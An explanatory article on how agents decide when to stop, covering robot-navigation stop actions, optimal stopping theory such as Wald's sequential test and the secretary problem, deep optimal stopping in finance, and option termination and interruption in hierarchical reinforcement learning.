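# How agents learned when to stop before language-model agents, and which lessons carry over

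## What it takes for an agent to decide that it is finished

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in an environment, observes the result and acts again. Most research on agents is about how to choose the next action. A narrower line of work is about how an agent that works over many steps can recognise that its task is complete, or that further steps are not worth taking, and stop on its own.

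Researchers in several fields faced this problem before anyone built agents out of language models. Statisticians asked when to stop collecting observations. Researchers in reinforcement learning asked when an agent should switch from one behaviour to the next, those in machine translation asked where a sentence should end, and those in robot navigation asked whether a robot can tell that it has arrived. Each field uses its own terms, but a few terms cover most of the ideas, and the example of a household robot can introduce them.

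### A robot walks to the sink

A robot in a hallway is given the instruction "walk to the kitchen sink". The robot is the agent, and its state is everything about its current situation that affects what happens next, including where it stands and which way it faces. The robot usually cannot observe this state directly, so it has to work out whether it is in the kitchen from a camera image and some memory of earlier images.

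At each step the robot takes an action, such as moving forward a quarter of a metre or turning left. Its policy is the rule that picks the action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of taking each available action, so a policy can involve chance. For example, at the end of the hallway the robot might turn left four times out of five and right otherwise.

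A reward is a number the robot receives after an action, and the designer chooses it so that more reward means a better job. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from that state on if it follows its policy. (Many formulations also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, which this example omits.) Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and stopping at the sink gives 20. Six steps from the sink, a robot that walks straight there and stops has a value of 20 − 6 = 14. Fifteen steps away, the value is 5. At twenty-five steps, the total would be −5, so a robot that maximizes reward does better to stop in the hallway and leave the task undone.

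An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start state until the agent stops or something else ends it.

### Three ways for an episode to end

The environment can end the episode on success. A simulator tracks the coordinates of the robot and the sink, so it can halt the run and record a success as soon as the two are less than a metre apart. The robot does not have to notice that it has arrived. If it wanders around the house for long enough, it will probably pass the sink, and the run will count as a success.

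A step limit can also end the episode. After 500 actions, say, the simulator halts the run wherever the robot happens to be.

Or the agent can end it, by taking a stop action, which different systems call STOP, DONE or FOUND.

Reinforcement-learning software already draws part of this distinction. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, separates "termination", which depends on the state the agent has reached, from "truncation", where time ran out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why the difference matters for learning. After a termination there are no further rewards, so the learning algorithm should value the future at zero. After a truncation the agent could have gone on collecting rewards, so the algorithm should estimate what was still to come. In the paper's example, a race car whose episode terminates at the finish line after the last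 lap may cross it on a course that would lead to a crash a second later, whereas a car whose episode is truncated there learns to drive as though the race continued. The scheme does not distinguish a stop that the agent chose from a success that the simulator detected, because both would be recorded as terminations.

A step limit changes an agent's best behaviour if the agent knows how many steps remain. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move lost the agent a point, standing still lost nothing, and every episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that knew how many steps remained learned to head for the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it was. An agent without that information always headed for the nearest goal, losing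 points on moves even when it could not arrive in time. Standing still is not quite a stop action, since the episode continues, but it reflects a similar judgement that nothing within reach is worth another step.

Only the stop action tests whether the agent knows it has finished. In 2018, some researchers were still ending navigation episodes automatically when the agent reached the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the report of a working group on robot navigation, recommended against this because an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal". It called for a dedicated action by which the agent signals that it is ready for evaluation.

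The distinction still affects results. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) reports 50 navigation episodes in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the moves. In 21 of them, the model stopped and the surrounding software accepted the stop. The other 29 ran into the action limit, and eight of those happened to end close enough to the goal to count as successes. One run ended 0.68 metres from the goal while the model's last decision was still to move forward. That is a very good result by distance, but it is evidence against the model having known where it was.

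A correct stop can also be luck. A robot that stops at random will sometimes stop at the sink, so a single episode is weak evidence. Researchers therefore compare rates of correct stops over hundreds of episodes.

### Two errors, and why they trade off

An agent with a stop action can miss a stop, by reaching a state where the task is complete and not stopping there, or stop prematurely, before the task is complete. A robot sent to the sink that walks past it and stops in the garage has missed a stop, even though it eventually stops in the wrong place. To catch such cases, navigation researchers report an oracle success rate alongside the ordinary success rate. The oracle rate counts every episode in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any moment.

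A robot that misses a stop can still turn round, though it uses extra steps and risks hitting the step limit, whereas a premature stop is final. *Learning to Stop* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives this as a reason to treat stopping differently from every other action, since a robot can correct a wrong turn later in the journey. *C²Nav* (2026), a more recent navigation system, requires more evidence before a stop for the same reason.

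Demanding more evidence before stopping, however, leads to more missed stops. Suppose the robot comes to a steel basin in bad light, and in this house such a view is the kitchen sink six times in ten and the laundry sink the other four. Over a hundred such moments, always stopping produces forty premature stops, while always walking on produces none but misses sixty correct stops. Mixing the two policies only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both at once, the robot has to get better at telling the basins apart, through better training or by taking a few steps for a closer look.

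*AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that follows written route instructions through simulated buildings. At each decision, the model estimates the probability that the goal is near and stops when the estimate exceeds 0.9. An episode succeeds if the model stops within 3 metres of the goal. Of the 5,284 decisions with estimates above 0.9, 55.6% were made within that distance, compared with 31.3% of decisions with estimates between 0.5 and 0.6. The model was therefore more likely to be near the goal when its estimate was higher, but much less likely than the estimate implied.

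The published shares imply that lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would increase the model's "stop" predictions from about 2,900 to about 6,900 for decisions within 3 metres, and from about 2,300 to about 9,200 for decisions further away.

Those are counts of single decisions, and an episode ends at the first "stop", so they do not translate directly into successes and failures. Karim and colleagues therefore replayed the recorded episodes at lower thresholds. At 0.5, the average episode ended after 20.1 decisions, down from 25.8, and the success rate fell from 53.3% to 50.8%. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the success rate varied by less than two percentage points. The successes gained and lost by lowering the threshold nearly cancelled out.

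### Four designs for the decision

Any agent that decides when it is finished has a stopping rule, which is a function from what it has seen so far to "stop" or "continue". Most systems that researchers have built use one of four designs.

One way to let an agent decide that it is finished is to put a stop action in the same list as its other actions. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave their agent six actions (left, right, up, down, forward and stop), and a neural network assigned each a probability at every step. The episode ended when stop had the highest probability.

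Another design uses a separate output for the decision to stop. At every step this output is either yes or no, and the system chooses a direction only after a "no". Xiang and colleagues built their system this way, and AlphaNav's separate stop probability is a similar design. *Structure over Reasoning* (2026) describes a version without a trained stop output. At each step, the system asks a vision-language model for a one-word answer to whether stopping here completes the task. It accepts a "yes" only if the current spot scores about as well as the best one visited so far.

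An agent can also decide that it has finished one part of its behaviour rather than the whole. Sutton and colleagues call such a part an option. It lasts several steps and has a condition for starting, a policy, and a termination function that gives the probability of the option ending in each state. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. The robot then picks its next option and continues its walk to the sink.

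The remaining design compares the value of stopping now with the continuation value, which is the expected result of taking at least one more step and acting well afterwards. Suppose the robot at the doubtful basin is 60% sure that it has found the right sink. It gets 20 points for stopping at the right sink and nothing for stopping at the wrong one, and it loses a point for each step. Stopping is worth 12. If two more steps would settle the question, and the real sink would otherwise be eight steps further on, then continuing is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 − 2 = 14.8, so the robot should keep looking. At 95% sure, stopping is worth 19 and looking is worth 17.6, so it should stop. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes the same comparison for options, where the agent breaks off the current option whenever continuing it is worth less than choosing again.

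These designs can overlap. A termination function may be derived from a comparison of values, and a yes-or-no output may be an attempt to approximate that comparison.

### Where the rule comes from

A designer can write a stopping rule by hand, but in most of the systems above the agent learns at least part of the rule in one of two ways.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded expert demonstrations. Teaching a robot to go to the sink this way takes many recordings of someone steering it there and stopping, each with dozens of movements and exactly one stop. A well-known weakness of the method is that experts rarely get lost, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do off the right route, such as in the pantry, where the trained robot can end up by mistake. One remedy is to let the half-trained policy drive, label every state it visits with the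 correct action, and train on those as well. Karim and colleagues did this and raised success from 43.9% to 49.3%. The same amount of extra training on expert-driven routes raised it by 0.1 percentage points.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns without demonstrations. It tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. It can learn to stop this way only if stopping affects the reward. For example, if a robot is learning to find a sink and the simulator ends every episode when it gets there, the robot won't learn a stop action because using one wouldn't increase its reward. The size of the rewards also matters. Early in training, the robot rarely finds the sink. If it loses a point for each step but nothing for stopping in the wrong place, the quickest way to improve its score is to stop in the hallway immediately.

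A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result and chooses again. It also has to decide when to stop, because one of its actions ends the episode. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a "task complete" call and a limit of 80 steps. On tasks that nobody could finish without outside help, a third of the runs continued until they reached the limit.

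## Optimal stopping: comparing one more step with its cost

An agent has no reason to give up on an impossible task if its steps cost nothing. When each step has a cost, continuing makes sense only while the expected improvement exceeds that cost. The theory of when to stop is called optimal stopping, and for simple problems mathematicians can calculate the answer exactly. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the theory to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out in 1945 when an experimenter can stop collecting observations. Snell extended it in 1952 to problems that don't involve statistics, and Chow, Robbins and Siegmund summarized the field in their 1971 book *Great Expectations*.

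### Working backwards from the last step

In the textbook definition, a stopping problem consists of a sequence of observations and a payoff for stopping after each one. The agent knows how probable every possible sequence is, but not what it will see next. It also knows the payoff for stopping at each point, which may depend on everything it has seen so far. The task is to find the stopping rule with the highest expected payoff.

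The standard method of solving such a problem is older than the theory of optimal stopping. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, found it in a puzzle that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. In the puzzle, a lottery has four tickets, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. A player draws one and either keeps it or discards it and draws again from the rest, up to a fixed number of draws.

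With two draws allowed, the player has to take the second ticket, so drawing again is worth the average of the remaining tickets. After a 2, the remaining tickets average 2.67 pounds, so the player should draw again. After a 3, they average 2.33 pounds, so the player should stop. Averaged over the four possible first tickets, the game is worth 3.17 pounds.

With three draws allowed, the player should no longer keep a 3 on the first draw. Rejecting it leaves the tickets 1, 2 and 4 with two draws to go, and the same calculation on those tickets gives 3.17 pounds, which is more than 3. The game is now worth 3.54 pounds. With four draws the player can draw every ticket, so the best plan is to keep drawing until the 4 turns up.

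This is backward induction. It starts at the last step, where there is no choice left, and moves towards the first, using one formula all the way:

Vₜ = max(payoff for stopping at step t, expected value of Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the value of having reached step t without stopping, and the expected value of Vₜ₊₁ is the continuation value. The agent should stop at the first step where the payoff from stopping is at least as large as the continuation value. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) takes the formula from a 1978 book by Shiryaev and applies it to when a salesperson should give up on a phone call.

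A later version of Cayley's puzzle, which Moser solved in 1956, replaces the tickets with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the continuation value with some number of draws left is v, then the value with one more draw left is (1 + v²)/2. Starting from zero with no draws left, this gives 0.5 with one draw left, 0.625 with two, 0.695 with three and 0.861 with ten. A player with ten draws left should therefore turn down a 0.8, while a player with one draw left should accept anything above 0.5. The value of continuing falls as the draws run out, which is why a step limit changes the best behaviour of an agent that knows about it, as Pardo and colleagues saw in their grid experiment.

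### Searching when every look has a price

Many problems have no last step to work back from. Someone selling a house, for example, gets one offer a day and can wait as long as they like, but every day of waiting costs money. Economists call the same problem job search, with wages in place of offers, and credit it to George Stigler. *Applications. Markov Models*, a later chapter of the same textbook, solves the problem with an argument about symmetry in time.

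Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.02 to obtain. A seller who turns down an offer has lost the 0.02 but is otherwise back where they started, with the same kind of offers still to come. The continuation value, x, is therefore the same every day, and the seller should accept the first offer of at least x.

To find x, consider a seller holding an offer of exactly x, who should be indifferent between taking it and paying for one more. The next offer beats x with probability 1 − x, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, and it has to equal the cost:

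(1 − x)²/2 = 0.02, so x = 0.8

One offer in five is above 0.8, so the seller waits for five offers on average and pays 0.10 for them. The accepted offer averages 0.9, which leaves a net 0.8. This equals the threshold because the threshold is the value of continuing, and at the start the seller has no offer to accept and can only continue.

The threshold stays the same after a run of poor offers. A seller who has paid for twenty of them should still hold out for 0.8, because the money is gone whatever they do next. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, applies the same reasoning about past costs to statistical tests. Being able to go back to an earlier offer doesn't change the threshold either. An offer that was too low to accept on Monday is still too low on Friday, because the seller's prospects are the same.

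Getting the cost right does matter. The table shows how sellers fare when each offer actually costs 0.02 and they follow the optimal rule for the cost they believe in.

| Believed cost per offer | Threshold | Average number of offers | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never stops | falls without limit |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 (correct) | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
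| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |

Being wrong by a factor of four costs the seller 0.05 in either direction, which is fairly forgiving. The extremes are very different from each other, though. A seller who badly overestimates the cost takes the first offer and still ends up with 0.48 on average. A seller who thinks that waiting is free never accepts less than the maximum, which in practice never comes, and goes on paying forever. (Researchers training options met a related problem when switching between behaviours was free, and added a price by hand, the deliberation cost.)

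A wrong belief about the offers can be just as bad. If offers really range from 0 to 0.7, a seller holding out for 0.8 never sells, whereas the right threshold would be about 0.53. A sensible seller would get suspicious after twenty offers in a row below 0.7, because the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand if offers did go up to 1. But a seller who learns from the offers is in a different position after each refusal, so a fixed threshold is no longer optimal, and the calculation gets much harder.

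### Knowing when the work is done

A house seller has to decide when an offer is good enough to accept. An agent working on a task faces a slightly different decision, because more work might still improve the result. The textbook gives an example of this from Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky (1982), about when to stop proofreading a manuscript, and notes that the same mathematics applies to when to stop testing software.

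Suppose a manuscript has 20 misprints on average, and each reading catches half of those that remain. A reading costs 10 pounds, and each misprint that reaches the printer costs 5 pounds. On average, the first reading removes ten misprints and saves 50 pounds, the second saves 25, and the third saves 12.50. A fourth would save only 6.25, less than it costs, so the optimal choice is to stop after three readings, even though two or three misprints are expected to remain. This assumes that the number of misprints already found doesn't help predict the number left, which is true if misprints follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, scattered errors.

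The proofreader only had to look one reading ahead. The next chapter of the textbook, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, calls a problem monotone if a further step that is not worth taking now will not become worth taking later. Looking one step ahead is optimal in such problems, but it fails when the benefit takes several steps to arrive. The robot at the doubtful basin needed two more steps to settle which sink it had found. The first step alone would have lost it a point and given it no information, so a robot looking one step ahead would have stopped, although the two-step plan was worth more.

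Shiryaev's change-point problem, from 1963, is the closest match to deciding that a task is complete. Someone monitors a machine whose behaviour will change at an unknown moment, and wants to raise an alarm soon after the change. An alarm before the change incurs a fixed penalty c, and an alarm after it incurs a penalty of one unit for every step of delay. If the change is the completion of a task and the alarm is a stop action, then c is the penalty for stopping too early, and the delay penalty applies to each step the agent takes after the task is complete.

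The person monitoring never sees the change itself and can only estimate the probability that it has happened. For a machine-repair version of this problem, *Applications. Markov Models* gives a simple optimal rule, which is to stop once that probability reaches a fixed threshold. AlphaNav uses a rule of this form, with a threshold of 0.9. But a threshold derived from costs works only if the probabilities are right, and AlphaNav's were much too high.

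### The secretary problem and its 37% rule

The best-known result in optimal stopping is probably the rule to reject the first 37% of candidates and then take the next one who is better than all of them. People tend to apply it well beyond the specific problem it solves.

An employer interviews a known number of applicants one at a time in random order. After each interview, the employer knows only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones and must hire or reject the applicant immediately. Rejected applicants cannot be called back, and the employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all the applicants.

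The best rule is to reject some share x of the applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. Suppose the best applicant comes after a share t of the interviews, where t is greater than x. The employer reaches that applicant only if the best of the earlier applicants was among those rejected automatically, which has probability x/t. Integrating x/t from t = x to t = 1 gives a success probability of −x ln x when there are many applicants. This probability is highest at x = 1/e, or about 37%, where it also equals 1/e.

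So the optimal rule fails 63% of the time. In 37% of cases, the best applicant was in the group that the employer rejected automatically, so the employer interviews everyone else without finding anyone better. In the other 26%, the employer hires someone else before reaching the best applicant.

Waiting is dangerous here because the employer can't go back to an earlier applicant, but the 37% depends on the other assumptions too. Ferguson, citing Gilbert and Mosteller, reports that the chance of getting the best applicant rises to 58% if the employer sees a numerical score for each one and knows how scores are distributed. The problem also assumes that interviews are free. A house seller who expected a hundred offers at 0.02 each and followed the rule would pay 0.74 for the 37 offers it required them to refuse. Ferguson therefore reserves the name "secretary problem" for problems where only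 relative rank counts, and complains that people still confuse these with search problems like house-selling.

### Wald's test: stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Wald's original problem involves deciding both when to stop and what is true. Suppose an agent thinks its task may be complete and can run a check as often as it likes. The check is right 80% of the time, whether or not the task is complete. How many times should the agent run it?

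*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the sequential probability ratio test. The agent tracks one ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the task is complete divided by their probability if it is not. The agent concludes that the task is complete if the ratio rises to an upper threshold, and that it is not complete if the ratio falls to a lower one. Otherwise, it runs another check.

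The thresholds follow from the error rates the designer will accept. Let α be the acceptable probability of declaring an unfinished task complete, and β the acceptable probability of declaring a complete task unfinished. Lehmann gives (1 − β)/α as a good approximation to the upper threshold and β/(1 − α) to the lower one. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

A pass is four times as probable if the task is complete as if it is not (0.8 against 0.2), so each pass multiplies the ratio by four and each failure divides it by four. A pass and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between their counts matters. Two more passes than failures give a ratio of 16, just short of the required 19, and three more give 64. The agent should therefore keep checking until passes outnumber failures by three, or the reverse.

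Because the ratio jumps from 16 to 64, the agent's error rate is about 1.5%, lower than its 5% target. It needs 4.8 checks on average. If it fixed the number of checks in advance and went with the majority, it would need seven to get below 5% and eleven to get down to 1.5%. The saving comes from the easy cases, where the first three checks agree and the agent stops.

In an example from Lehmann, a sequential test needs about 30 observations on average to decide whether something happens 5% or 17% of the time, while a fixed-size test needs 57. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test.

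That guarantee covers only the two possibilities the test was designed to tell apart. In another of Lehmann's examples, the test is between success rates of 40% and 60%, with error rates of half a percent. A fixed-size test takes 160 observations. If the true rate is 50%, the sequential test takes 170 on average, because the observations favor neither rate. Our agent does worse if its check is no better than a coin toss. It will run nine checks on average before reaching a lead of three one way or the other, and it will be wrong half the time while treating its answer as almost certainly right.

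Choosing the error rates implicitly sets how bad a wrong verdict is relative to the cost of a check. *Applications. Markov Models* derives the same test from the recursion by assigning a cost to every observation and a loss to a wrong verdict. When the agent is almost sure either way, another check can't reduce the expected loss much, so it should stop. This produces the two thresholds. For the 80% check, starting from even odds and with both kinds of wrong verdict equally bad, a lead of three is optimal if a wrong verdict costs between about 44 and 154 times as much as a check. A smaller lead is better below that range, and a larger one above it.

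### Why repeating the same check adds less than it seems

Multiplying the ratio by four for every pass is correct only if the checks err independently. Both *Applications. Markov Models* and Lehmann assume this, but the assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the robot decides whether it is at the kitchen sink by running an image classifier three times on the same photograph. It gets the same answer each time, so the ratio climbs to 64 and the robot calculates a 1.5% chance of error, when the actual chance is still 20%.

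Less extreme cases are also bad. Suppose one task in ten is misleading, so every check on it gives the wrong answer, while on the other nine each check is independently right eight times out of nine. Checks are still right 80% of the time overall, so testing the check once on each of many tasks would show nothing unusual. But an agent that waits for a lead of three is now wrong 10.2% of the time instead of 1.5%. Almost all of its errors are on the misleading tasks, where the first three checks agree on the wrong answer.

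Raising the threshold doesn't help, because repeating the check only removes errors that vary from one run to the next. The error rate will not go below 10% however many times the agent repeats it. To do better, the agent would have to use a different check that doesn't fail on the same tasks. The agent can't discover the problem from its own results, since three quick passes look the same on a misleading task as on an easy one.

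### Learning the rule from simulated futures

In all of these examples, someone could write down the probabilities and do the sum. For larger problems the sum becomes impractical, because the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of quantities the agent has to track. Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen (2018) put the practical limit of the traditional methods at about three quantities in *Deep optimal stopping*.

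Much of the work on overcoming that limit comes from finance, where some contracts let the holder choose when to cash them in. For example, a contract might pay the amount by which a share price exceeds 100 on the day the holder cashes it in. Cashing in early gives up the chance of a higher price, so the holder faces a stopping problem, and the bank that sells the contract has to solve it to know what to charge.

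Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation* (the title uses "option" in the financial sense), estimate the continuation value by regression. The method works like this:

1. Simulate thousands of possible price paths from today to the last date.
2. On the last date, record what the contract pays on each path.
3. Go back one date. Fit a curve that predicts, from the prices on this date, what each path goes on to pay later. The height of the curve is the estimated continuation value.
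4. On every path where cashing in now pays at least as much as the curve predicts, replace the later payoff with the present one.
5. Repeat until the first date.

The curve keeps hindsight out of the stopping rule. The simulation already contains what happens next on each path, so a rule that compared the present payoff with that path's actual future would use information that no holder has. Suppose cashing in at a price of 110 pays 10, and the simulated paths passing near 110 go on to pay between 0 and 40, with an average of 11. The holder should wait, even though waiting turns out badly on many of those paths. Stentoft writes in *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation* that Carriere combined regression with simulation for this purpose in 1996, though the method became popular only after Longstaff and Schwartz.

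Becker and colleagues train the stop decision directly instead of estimating the continuation value. They also start at the last date, where the holder has to stop, and work backwards, with a separate neural network for each date. Each network takes the current prices as input and outputs a probability of stopping. Its score on a simulated path is the probability of stopping times the payoff from stopping now, plus the probability of continuing times the payoff from following the networks already trained for later dates. Training adjusts the network to raise its average score over many paths. After training, the holder stops whenever the probability of stopping is at least one half.

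The probability is needed only for training. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.45 changes the score a little and shows which direction is better, whereas a network that could answer only yes or no would leave the training procedure nothing to adjust gradually. Training worked better when the network also received the payoff for stopping now as an input, although it could have computed that payoff from the prices.

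In one of their tests, the contract depends on five shares, each starting at 100. The holder can cash it in on any of ten evenly spaced dates over three years, and it pays the amount by which the highest share price on that date exceeds 100. The trained rule earned an average of 26.156 over about four million new price paths. The contract is worth what the best possible rule would earn on average, so this figure estimates a lower bound on its value.

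Becker and colleagues also estimated an upper bound, to see how much better the best rule might be. They imagined a holder who sees each whole path in advance and picks the best date, but whose payoff is reduced by a penalty for that foresight. The penalty averages zero for anyone who decides without foresight, so the imaginary holder does at least as well as the best rule without foresight. An ideal penalty would cancel the holder's advantage exactly. With a penalty built from the trained networks, the upper estimate was 26.162. The 95% confidence interval for the contract's true value runs from 26.138 to 26.174, so even the best rule could be only slightly better. Each of the two estimates took about 28 seconds on a single graphics card.

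With 500 shares, the two estimates were 116.235 and 116.616, a gap of about 0.3%. A follow-up, *Solving high-dimensional optimal stopping problems using deep learning* (2019), covered problems with up to 5,000 dimensions.

The method can also handle problems where the current state isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Becker and colleagues tried it on a random path in which every movement is correlated with all the earlier ones, so a good decision requires the whole history. They gave the networks that history as input, one number for each of 100 time steps. A robot that has to remember which rooms it has passed also needs its history, although camera images are a much larger input than a hundred numbers.

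Both methods work as well as they do because the simulator supplies the payoff for stopping at every point on every path, even where the current rule would have continued. It can do this because the holder's decision to wait doesn't affect the share price. Each path can therefore train the decision on every date, without trial stops to learn the payoffs.

A robot's recorded journeys have only half of this property. The simulator provides the robot's distance from the goal at every point, so researchers can score a stop anywhere along the recorded route. This let Karim and colleagues replay AlphaNav's episodes at lower thresholds, which make the robot stop earlier on the same path. A threshold above 0.9 would sometimes have kept the robot going past the end of the recording, which doesn't show what the robot would have done next.

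## Options: behaviours that carry their own ending condition

Unlike a house seller, who stops once, a robot fetching a cup from the kitchen has to stop many times, because each part of the job, such as walking to the door or opening it, must end before the next can begin. A fixed duration rarely works for such parts. In a 1998 report, Sutton and colleagues give the example of washing a car, which it makes most sense to do until the car is clean, however long that takes.

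In the framework that Sutton and colleagues published in full in 1999, each behaviour includes its own ending condition. They call such a behaviour an option. It has a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step, so its β is 1 everywhere.

### Four rooms with doorways

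The standard example is a grid of four rooms connected by single-cell doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but a third of its moves go in one of the other three directions. Each room has two doorways, and Sutton and colleagues wrote one option for each, eight in all. An option can start anywhere in its room, and its policy takes the shortest path to the target doorway while avoiding the other. The termination probability β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including in the doorways.

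An option therefore ends when the agent reaches the target doorway or when a slip carries it into the wrong one, so ending doesn't imply success. Similarly, an option for docking a robot with its battery charger might end when the robot has docked or when it loses sight of the charger. An option can also have a time limit, but its termination function then has to depend on what has happened since the option began, because the current state alone doesn't show how long the option has been running.

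Options like these make planning faster. With the goal in a doorway, two rounds of calculation gave every cell in the grid an accurate value. Planning with single moves extended the accurate region by only one cell per round.

### When an option runs for too long

In the simplest way of using options, known as call-and-return, a higher-level policy picks an option, waits until the option's termination function ends it, and then picks again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares such behaviours to subroutines in a computer program, which run to completion before the main program continues.

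Under call-and-return, the agent can change course only where an option ends. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, none of the eight doorway options ended there, so an agent restricted to those options could only run between doorways and sometimes reach the goal by chance.

An option can also keep running after it has stopped being useful. In another of their examples, the task is to move a weight along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2 as quickly as possible. One option brings the weight to rest at position 1. Another can start anywhere beyond 0.5 and brings it to rest at position 2. Each ends only when the position and speed are within 0.0001 of their targets. The agent therefore has to brake almost to a stop at position 1 before it can switch options and accelerate again, even though the task doesn't require a stop there. The trip takes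 over 200 steps, compared with 121 if the agent can switch before the first option ends.

### Interruption: reconsidering at every step

Switching before an option has ended is called interruption, and the agent can decide when to do it from values that it has already calculated. Q(s, o) is the total reward it can expect from state s if it carries on with option o until the option ends and then follows its usual higher-level policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it lets the higher-level policy choose afresh in s. The agent interrupts the option whenever

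Q(s, o) < V(s)

Suppose a robot stands at one end of a hallway ten steps long. The kitchen door is four steps along, and the sink is three steps inside the kitchen. The robot loses a point for each step and earns 20 for reaching the sink. One option walks the robot down the hallway and ends only at the far end. Another takes it to the sink but can start only at the kitchen door or beyond it. The higher-level policy picks the sink option whenever it is available.

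Under call-and-return, the robot walks ten steps to the far end, six back to the door and three to the sink, and earns 20 − 19 = 1 point. The table shows the points it can expect from different places in the hallway.

| Steps along the hallway | Value of carrying on | Value of choosing afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (kitchen door) | 5 | 17 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | option has ended | 11 |

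Before the door, continuing and choosing again have equal value because walking down the hallway is the only option available. At the door, choosing again is worth 12 points more than continuing, so the robot interrupts the hallway option and turns in. It reaches the sink in seven steps and earns 13 points instead of 1.

Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting in this way never lowers the policy's value from any starting state. If the agent has any chance of reaching a state where it interrupts, the value strictly increases.

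To see why, imagine an agent that may interrupt only the first option it runs and then goes back to call-and-return. Until it interrupts, it behaves as it would have otherwise. When it interrupts, it swaps a future worth Q(s, o) for one worth V(s), which is higher. Letting it interrupt one option therefore can't make it do worse. The same argument applies to each later option in turn, until the agent is free to interrupt them all.

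The argument depends on Q and V being the correct values for the original policy. The agent can avoid interrupting in states where it lacks reliable values, but where it does interrupt, an error in the values can waste many steps. Suppose the door at step 4 leads to a store room, the kitchen is at the far end, and the robot wrongly values the sink option at 17 when it reaches the door. It interrupts its walk, searches the store room and comes out again. If nothing has corrected the estimate, the comparison at the door gives the same result, and the robot may go in and out until it reaches the step limit. A robot committed to the hallway option would have reached the far end.

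### What interruption gained in experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task in an open two-dimensional space. Each step moved the agent 0.01 units in any direction, and the aim was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. They placed seven landmarks in the space, one at the goal. Each landmark had an option that moved the agent straight towards it. The option could start only within a certain distance of the landmark and ended when the agent arrived.

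| Way of acting | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Best route with every option run to its end | 600 |
| Same options and values, with interruption | 474 |
| Best possible route using single steps | 425 |

Without interruption, the agent had to touch each landmark on its route before heading for the next. Interruption let it cut the corners, which removed 72% of the excess over the best possible route. Some excess remained because the agent could still only move straight towards one landmark or another. The agent made this improvement by comparing existing values at each step, without any new planning.

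Interruption can also help when no option ends where the agent needs to stop. In *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) put a goal away from the doorways in the four-rooms grid and gave the agent only options that led to doorways. With interruption, the agent could start towards a doorway, stop beside the goal and switch to another option. It earned reward at a higher rate than an agent that ran each option to its end.

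The benefit of interrupting an option is clearest when circumstances change while it is running. Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, simulated a plane that had to observe several sites and return to base before its fuel ran out. It earned a reward for a site only if the sky there was clear, and the weather could change during the flight. Planning with one option per site reduced the problem from about 24.3 billion state-action pairs to 874,800 state-option pairs. Over 100 missions, the plane earned significantly more with interruption than without. These results used exact values, but in preliminary experiments with crudely learned values, interruption did almost as well.

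*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) also supports interruption with learned values. Liu and Jing trained agents with call-and-return, then let them choose an option again at every step. In twelve versions of the four-rooms grid with different random disturbances and numbers of options, this reduced the average number of steps by 6% to 28%. In a simulated robot-navigation task with a series of subgoals and random events, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. In three other robot tasks, it rose by only two or three percentage points.

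But choosing again at every step worked badly during training. An option learns from the reward it gets when it ends, and constant switching often cut options off before then.

Liu and Jing also show that interruption doesn't by itself produce the best policy. In a small grid that they solved exactly, an agent trained for call-and-return needs 12 steps on average, or 11 if it may choose again at every step. A higher-level policy optimized for choosing at every step needs 8. The same policy needs 14 under call-and-return, so the best choice of option depends on whether the agent will have to finish it.

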